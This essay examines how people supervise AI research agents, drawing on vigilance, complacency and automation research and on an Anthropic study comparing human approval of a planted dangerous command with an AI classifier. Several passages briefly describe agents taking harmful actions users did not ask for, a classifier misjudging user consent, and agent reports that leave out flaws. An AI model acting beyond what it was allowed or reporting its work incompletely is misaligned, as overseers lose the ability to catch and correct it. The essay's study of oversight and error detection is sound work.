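Frequent review might also discourage ambitious work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this idea on human scientists by comparing two funders of life science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, tolerates early failure and gives its investigators a lot of freedom. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, come with short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that punish failure.

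HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would have been biased in its favour. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. They used propensity-score weighting, which meant estimating each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record and giving more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees. They combined this with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. For example, if the HHMI scientists went from two high-impact papers a year to four while the NIH scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one extra paper a year.

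*make better science less limits longer time* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009), a blog post about the study, reports that the HHMI group had 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and that the study followed their work through 2006. They produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their research moved into new areas.

The weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the data, and HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that the scientists' earlier records didn't show. The two schemes also differ in several ways, so the result can't separate the effect of longer gaps between reviews from that of greater freedom or tolerance of failure.

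It is even less clear that the result applies to AI agents. A scientist who faces a review in two years may choose a safe project to protect their laboratory and career. An agent has no laboratory or career to protect, so if it favours quick results, the cause is more likely to be its training or instructions. Being told to report its best result so far every evening might well push it towards small, safe improvements. A supervisor could test this by giving copies of one agent the same problem with different reporting schedules.

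The reviewer's behaviour may carry over better to agents. A reviewer who sees weak early results can lose patience with a promising idea, whether a person or an agent is working on it. In the invented project, this is mostly a risk for the attacker, whose unusual ideas may fail many times before one gets past the detector. There is little reason to give the builder the same freedom. The study measured successful papers, while a project that depends on correct labels has more to lose from one bad dataset than it can gain from an original one.

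### The case for watching closely at the start

Supervisors can reply that close supervision is worthwhile early in a project because they learn how the agent fails. At that stage, the researcher can only guess at the numbers used to set the review interval and the control limits, and anything learned is useful for the rest of the project.

The interval formula can be used to estimate how much this could save. Suppose a researcher spends three hours following an agent's first day of work, at $100 an hour, and this raises their chance of finding an error from 30% to 50%. If they then review at the best interval, the lowest hourly cost for that agent falls from about $34 to $24. Over 240 hours, this saves about $2,200 for $300 of the researcher's time. The saving would be smaller if the researcher can't review that often, and the lessons may stop applying when the company replaces the model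 or gives the agent a different kind of task.

This is a good argument for watching closely but a weaker one for correcting often. A researcher can read everything an agent does on the first day and leave its method alone unless something is clearly wrong. This shows how the agent handles its own mistakes, and the first runs give a clean measure of the noise. A researcher who corrects every odd result learns mainly how the agent responds to corrections. Some errors need an immediate response, such as a labelling mistake that would spread to hundreds of answers, but these are usually faults with an identifiable cause rather than disappointing numbers.

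In the invented project, the researcher could spend two of the five reserve hours on the builder's and attacker's first day of work. Meanwhile, the runner could repeat its trial on practice answers five times at the same threshold to give the researcher control limits before the full dataset arrives.

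## Why people stop noticing errors

A researcher who follows the builder closely may find half of its errors on the first day but far fewer on day eight, after a week in which nearly everything looked fine. Detection probability can fall during a project, and even during a single hour, although the interval formula treats it as fixed. Psychologists have studied such declines since the Second World War, first in people watching a screen for rare signals and later in people watching automation for rare failures.

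### Mackworth's clock

British airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

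Mackworth built a test as dull as the job. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, an average of once every 100 seconds, and the participant had to report each skip.

People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Shalev calls it drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% in the first half hour and slower after that. In many later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

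Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. In a third version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants knew to be on high alert and expect more signals, but this made no difference. A supervisor should therefore not assume that knowing the work is safety-critical will help reviewers find more errors.

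### Seeing less or reporting less

A person may miss a signal because it looks like everything else, or because they noticed something odd and decided that it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals that the person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-signals that they report as signals. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The theory also measures the person's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a signal.

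Suppose a reviewer starts the day by flagging 80% of faulty files and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. By the afternoon, the reviewer flags 60% of faulty files and 3% of sound ones. d′ is still about 2.1, so the reviewer can tell faulty files from sound ones as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before flagging a file. If the reviewer had still been flagging 10% of sound files in the afternoon, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5, and the reviewer would have become worse at telling them apart.

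Researchers have long disagreed about which of these happens. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, traces the dispute to 1963, when one team attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another to lower sensitivity. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms even at the start, so the false alarm rate has no room to fall. If their criterion becomes stricter, only the hit rate drops, and the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or half asleep, which can also look like a change in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation covers every case and think it would be a mistake to rule out real losses of sensitivity.

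One explanation for the decline is that people tend to begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. The psychologist Angus Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found support for this explanation. Similarly, a reviewer who has found no faults in forty of the builder's files may need more evidence to believe that something is wrong with the forty-first. This adjustment reduces false alarms, but the average error rate is a poor guide to how suspicious to be when a single missed error could put an unsafe model into use.

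Some conditions make the decline worse. People catch fewer signals when ordinary events go by faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Results for more complicated tasks conflict. In one experiment, people watching three displays at once began to miss signals almost from the start. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout.

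Errors should be easier to notice when reviewing research than when watching a clock, because a skipped step on the clock is over in a second, while a mistake in a file stays there and the reviewer can slow down and reread it. Klein and Feltmate urge caution in applying the laboratory findings to real work. In agent supervision, the closest match to the clock task is probably a stream of approval prompts, which arrive quickly, look alike and disappear once the person answers.

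### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves. When people supervise automation, the machine finds most of the signals and they have to notice only the ones it misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people do this. Its 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and had to catch any system malfunction that an automatic monitoring routine missed.

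Parasuraman and colleagues varied the reliability of the automated routine, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Its reliability stayed low or stayed high throughout for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied. The researchers called this complacency.

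People may stop checking automation when its reliability is steady rather than changing, even if the automation isn't very good. An agent that makes about the same number of mistakes every day could lead its supervisor to settle into a routine and stop checking.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They did worse when they also had to steer and manage the fuel. The researcher in the invented project must also divide their attention, among four agents and perhaps other work. Testing someone on one agent's output in a quiet room would probably overestimate how many errors they find in an ordinary week.

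People are also better at noticing some automation failures than others. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. The automation could raise a false alarm or miss something it should have flagged. Participants overlooked the misses about two and a half times as often as the false alarms, and they detected fewer failures of both kinds when their workload was high.

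This is probably because a false alarm prompts people to check the result, while a miss doesn't. Suppose the overlap test in the detector project compares answers word for word. If it wrongly reports a match, the researcher opens the two files and sees the mistake within a minute. But if the builder has reworded the 400 reused answers, the test passes and the researcher has no particular reason to open the files.

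### When a missed error is not complacency

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have been checking more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like the cockpit study had not shown that people should have. Nobody can look at everything at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. A missed signal is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy required. To show that, an experimenter has to work out the best strategy and record where the person looked.

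Suppose a fault light stays on for ten seconds, and a pilot with other duties does best overall by checking it every 40 seconds. If faults begin at random moments, this pilot will catch only a quarter of them, but isn't complacent, because checking more often would make overall performance worse. A pilot who checks every 20 seconds catches half the faults but neglects the flying. One who checks every 60 seconds catches about a sixth and is complacent, because that is less often than is best. An experimenter who measured only the detection rate would rank the pilot who checks every 20 seconds first, and might describe the other two as complacent.

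*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of the tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation followed a strategy with a higher penalty than necessary. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, while growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The result depends on the penalties in the model, but it is a good reason to doubt that a low detection rate alone is enough to infer a person's state of mind.

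The objection matters for how an organisation treats a missed error. In *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki warn that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If the researcher misses a mistake in the attacker's code because the plan assigned those hours to checking the dataset, the plan may be at fault, or whoever wrote it may have accepted that risk. If the plan set aside several hours to read a sample of the labels and the researcher skimmed them in twenty minutes, "complacency" fits better.

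Aerossurance also describes a near miss on a railway close to Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site while trains were running, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. The article recommends asking, as the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggests, whether people failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. A supervisor who has never heard of test answers leaking from training data needs to learn about it, while one who knows about it but expects the release committee to catch it needs to learn that the committee reads only the report.

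By the same reasoning, it can be rational to approve prompts without reading them properly. To use invented figures, suppose one approval prompt in 2,000 contains a harmful command, reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour, and careful reading catches half of the harmful commands. The reading costs about $0.56 per prompt, or about $2,200 for each harmful command stopped. Skipping it is sensible for someone working on a copy of a project that they can restore in five minutes, but not for someone whose agent could delete the only copy of the raw answers. People may well carry the habit from the first kind of project to the second without noticing.

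### Losing track of the work

A supervisor who notices that something has gone wrong must also work out what to do about it, and may no longer have the knowledge to do so. People who only watch a system can lose their understanding of its state, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, made some of the choices. When the system failed, people had to decide for themselves, and they took longer if they had low situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the automation was working.

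Reduced vigilance, complacency, and changes in the information that reaches the operator could all contribute to a loss of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause in their experiment was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who watches a program choose a route can follow every step and still retain much less than someone who had to compare the alternatives and so remembers why one was better.

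An alert supervisor can still be out of the loop. Suppose that on day six of a research project, every answer in the detector test has the same score. The researcher sees at once that this can't be right, but to fix it, they have to know which version of the dataset the runner used, why the builder changed the file format on day three, and whether the attacker's answers are in the same format. A researcher who made those choices can guess where the fault is, but one who only approved them has to reconstruct three days of the agents' decisions or ask the agents, whose account may contain the mistake.

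A small part in the work may be enough to keep someone involved. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, put 12 experienced pilots in a flight simulator. They always steered by hand while watching a panel of lights and gauges for abnormal readings and dealing with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. In another, it left the release to the pilot. The pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept this final decision, even though it gave them slightly more to do.

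The pilot's role in that condition resembles answering an approval prompt. But targets appeared about once a minute in six-minute trials, so each pilot made about six decisions, all about firing a weapon. The experiment supports keeping a person in charge of a few important actions, but it doesn't show that approving several hundred routine commands would keep anyone alert.

### The dispute over degrees of automation

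If passive watching makes people miss errors, giving more of the job to a machine should make its failures harder to handle. Endsley called this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what it is doing and are less likely to be able to take over when needed.

An earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had a similar result. Thirty people controlled a simulated system at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Performance under normal conditions improved the most when the automation carried out decisions, but people then recovered less well when it failed.

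Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given stage or takes on later stages of the task. A higher degree improved routine performance, but it lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

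An AI research agent is well past that boundary, since it chooses and carries out its own actions for hours at a time. If the pattern holds for research, the supervisor of a highly capable agent should expect better results on most days and more trouble when the agent goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the trade-off would hold outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested for it with trained operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find it. They argue that real process control is far more complex than the laboratory tasks, so results from one may not carry over to the other. Laboratory failures also tend to occur at random, whereas a failure in a real plant usually has a cause, and an experienced operator may recognise the signs.

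In a reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argued that the plant study had not properly tested the effect. It did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains on ordinary days with losses when something went wrong. They also objected to how it measured situation awareness and suggested that it might have had too few participants to detect a difference. They pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern.

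The reply gives specific reasons to think that the study finding no effect could easily have missed one, which would make it weak evidence against an effect. But the meta-analysis can't establish how large the effect is for experts in complicated jobs, because few of its experiments involved such people. Supervising research is complicated and usually done by experts, so it is more like operating the plant than like most of those experiments. However, plant operators train for failures, while few researchers have practised taking over a half-finished project from an agent. A cautious supervisor would assume that taking over will be slow and leave time for it, without relying on a particular estimate of the delay.

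More recent work suggests that the combination of aids matters as well as the degree of automation. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025), people looked for aircraft on course to come too close to each other. A simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and a more automated one handled more of the decision. Having both could help when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people noticed fewer of the failures, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention.

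Agents' reports often combine a conclusion with a list of things to check. The analyst might conclude that the detector passes and list five results for the researcher to verify. If the analyst has overlooked the problem with the dataset, its conclusion is wrong and the dataset won't be on the list. A researcher who carefully checks all five results will find no errors and feel more confident in the conclusion.

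### A planted command in Claude Code

Almost all of this evidence comes from people watching dials, aircraft and industrial plants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test in which people supervised an AI agent. The agent, Claude Code, writes software and can ask for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", an AI classifier reviews the commands instead and blocks the ones it judges dangerous.

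A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

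The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
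| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to the classifier here. The two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers would have refused about 17 of them, rather than six, if they had caught these as often as the others. Some commands were presumably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous, so the human check was weakest where the classifier had already failed.

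Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This looks like a vigilance decrement, and the conditions were right for one, with a single signal among dozens of similar events. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts before it appeared may have clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor assigned the command's position at random, so some of the decline may come from differences between testers rather than time spent on the task. A decline over the session also can't explain why the early rate was so low, at 17%.

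According to the interval formula, such a fall could nearly double the total cost. With the costs assumed for the detector project, a reviewer with a detection probability of 17% should check every 2.2 hours, at a total cost of $46 an hour per agent. At 5%, the reviewer should check every 1.1 hours, and the total cost rises to $88. These percentages may not transfer to half-hour reviews, which are a different task from answering a prompt.

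### Rejected plans and approved actions

In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

The low rejection rate doesn't by itself prove that people aren't reading. Most single actions are harmless, and if only 3% were unwelcome, a perfect reviewer would reject 3%. The planted commands are much better evidence, because reviewers should have refused every one. Similarly, a user who rejects a plan has not necessarily found an error. Many probably wanted something different, or realised what they wanted only when they read the plan.

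Still, the difference fits the older experiments. Plans come less often than commands, and a plan describes a purpose that users can compare with their own. That comparison encourages the active thinking that Endsley and Kiris found missing when people only watch. In the detector project, a plan might include the sentence "take 400 deceptive answers from the existing collection", and a researcher who read it could ask which collection. The matching command would show only two file paths. But the plan helps only if it mentions the collection, and an agent that doesn't see the overlap as a problem may leave that detail out.

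### How far the prompt study carries over

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and with over a thousand testers, chance can account for only about two percentage points either way. But the company chose to compare the classifier with people clicking through prompts, as many users do, rather than with people who had the time and a reason to examine each command.

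The classifier's 89% was also measured on commands meant to be clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same system, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says there that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeats this in the August post. The planted-command result suggests that such a review would have to be very different from answering prompts.

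The testers had little at stake because they were paid to get through a session and weren't working on their own projects or with files they cared about. A researcher whose own dataset is at risk would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, which answers part of the objection. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits.

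The largest gap is between a dangerous command and a flawed experiment. A reviewer can tell from the screen alone that a command to delete a database is dangerous. But no single command reveals the builder's 400 reused answers, and it takes judgement to decide whether lies told on instruction can stand in for other lies. Reviewers who approve commands one at a time would surely catch these errors less often than the testers caught the planted commands. Reviewers who spend four hours with the data might do much better, since they would be looking for something in particular. No study has measured either rate for people who supervise research agents over days, so the 50% detection probability in the detector project remains a guess. The planted-command study gives little reason to think that guess is cautious.

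## Keeping reviewers able to find errors

According to the interval formula, finding more errors in each review saves more than reviewing more often. Psychologists and engineers have tried or proposed four ways to raise the detection rate or keep it from falling. Supervisors can do part of the work by hand, have someone plant known errors in what they review, change the display they read, or practise their skills without the machine. The evidence is uneven, since the most careful experiments had students look for letters on a screen and the only experiments with AI agents had twelve participants each.

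### Doing part of the work by hand

Handing an automated task back to a person from time to time can keep them involved in it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes this as a well-understood way to prevent complacency, and its simulation of a human operator reproduces the effect. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy as one of seven studies that found benefits from changing the level of automation during the work. None of this work involved people supervising research, so it doesn't show how often research supervisors should take tasks back from AI agents.

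Hancock warns that people face an added burden whenever they take up manual control or give it up. For a researcher taking a task back, this is mostly the time needed to find the right files and remember what the columns mean, so the task should be small.

In research, the closest equivalent is to redo one analysis by hand. Rerunning the agent's script doesn't count, because it takes no thought and a faulty script gives the same wrong answer twice. The researcher has to start from the raw material and reach a result before looking at the agent's. In the invented project, the researcher could label 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the builder's labels. If the builder got 4% of its labels wrong, there is an 87% chance that the sample includes at least one mislabeled answer.

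The researcher could also use the detector's raw scores to calculate a separate success rate for each source of answers. Anyone who sees 100% for the reused answers and 92% for the new ones will want to know why, but the analyst's single figure of 95.2% doesn't show the difference.

This kind of work is itself a check, so the hour is useful even if it doesn't improve the researcher's attention later in the week.

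### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues introduced this problem to visual search research, and researchers have since found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in half.

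The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the total number of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who finds many wrong axis labels in an agent's reports shouldn't assume they would also notice a leak of training data, which might turn up once a year.

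*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one helped. The failures included obvious ones, such as making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The successful remedy interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. Making people slow down did not help, which is a reason to doubt rules that require a reviewer to keep a file open for ten minutes before approving it.

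### Planting errors to sharpen attention

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether scattering known targets through the work would help as much as showing them in a burst. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained one. In one block, the researchers added 50 trials with a T and circled it after each response. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and scattering the added trials worked about as well as a burst in the middle.

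In another experiment, 160 students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. When a letter made up only a fifth of the planted targets, they improved slightly at finding it. Planting typing mistakes in an agent's work would probably just teach reviewers to find typing mistakes, so someone who plants errors should plant several kinds, chosen from the list of errors that could change a decision.

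In a third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students. Planted trials raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Most of the gain came from students looking directly at more of the targets. False alarms did not change significantly, unlike in the earlier study with bursts. A final experiment suggested that planted trials work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

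If that is right, planting a few errors won't make reviewers much more attentive. In the first experiment, the ordinary trials contained 25 targets and the researchers added 50, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. A supervisor who plants one error a month will learn something about how well the reviewers find errors but probably won't make them more alert.

Airports already test screeners on the job by planting fake threats. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues suggest that the images may also help screeners find real threats.

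A second reviewer may help as much as planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. But experiments have given conflicting results on whether using two searchers reduces the tendency to miss rare targets, and a second reviewer takes far more time than a set of planted errors.

All of these searches took seconds, and the targets were visible on the screen. Finding a flaw in an experiment takes much longer and depends more on knowledge. I expect planted errors to help a researcher who knows about a fault but has stopped looking for it more than one who has never heard of it.

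### Using planted errors to measure detection

Even if planted errors don't sharpen a reviewer's attention, they replace the guess about detection probability with a measurement. If a colleague plants n errors and the reviewer finds k of them, the estimate is:

p ≈ k / n

Testing a reviewer on only a few errors gives a rough estimate of how often they find them. A reviewer who finds five of ten errors could have a true detection probability anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Finding 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%.

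The share of planted errors a reviewer finds can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If a reviewer finds 60% of the planted errors and nine real ones, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the work contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and about six remain. Planted errors are often easier to find, because someone had to think of them. In that case, the reviewer finds less than 60% of real errors, and the estimate of six is too low.

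Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a test needs sound work as well as faulty work, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. They recommend calculating d′ from both hits and false alarms. In their worked example, a reviewer who finds 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases has a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewer became suspicious enough to flag 20% of sound cases, they would find 79% of the errors without being any better at telling faulty work from sound work. That could be worthwhile just before a release decision, when missing an error is much worse than spending an hour on false alarms.

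Automatic tests should be checked in the same way. If a colleague rewords ten answers from the detector's training data and adds them to a copy of the dataset, the researcher can see whether the overlap test finds them. Gan and Gan suggest repeating such tests on current work, because a checker can fail silently when the work becomes different from what the checker was built for.

A colleague who plants errors in research should change only a copy, keep a list of the changes where neither the reviewer nor the agents can read it, and make sure that nobody runs an experiment on the copy. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call planted errors "canaries" and propose that missing one should lead to a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the scores to judge employees.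 Reviewers who fear that may learn to look for canaries instead of real errors.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Reviewers may also miss errors because the agent's record is hard to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

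The first study used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

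In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a flowchart of a sensible plan doesn't show whether the agent carried it out correctly.

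For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the matching steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
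| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. With so few people, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction in time (g = 0.65) includes zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

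Participants made 48 judgements with each display and got 35 right with the ordinary one and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from accepting two more of the right answers.

The harm from the change in confidence could outweigh the benefit of the time saved. With the ordinary display, people who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong, so a team could have asked for a second opinion when confidence was low. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

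The display's green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A list of requirements for research should base its marks on evidence the agent didn't write, such as a test result or a file count. Where no such evidence exists, it should mark the requirement as unknown.

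Catching 13 of 24 errors is a detection probability of 54%, close to the guess of 50% in the detector project. But these participants had an easier job than someone looking for one rare flaw in ten days of work. They knew they had to judge each answer, and half of the answers were wrong. They had a browser and could redo the task themselves.

### Keeping the skill

A better display helps little if the reviewer no longer knows what a sound analysis looks like. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automation leaves people to monitor the system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill, but automation removes the everyday work that maintains both.

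Some of the closest evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopy at several centres where doctors began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

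Studies of airline pilots support this. Pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. This suggests that a research supervisor's ten years of experience may not make up for a year without doing any analysis, though nobody has tested that.

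Some regulators set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Tracking how much people practice also matters. In 2016, a government auditor found that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did it.

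Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising AI agents itself weakens the abilities that supervision needs. Their position paper has no new experiment and draws on older automation research, developers' accounts of their own work and early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether people who supervise agents for months become worse at finding errors. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which tired people approve plans that are easy to skim and developers then train agents on those approvals, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

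People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One counterargument is that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must follow and authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. People who read agents' work every day might get better at spotting agents' typical mistakes even as they get slower at writing the analysis themselves. Regular tests with planted errors would show which change is larger.

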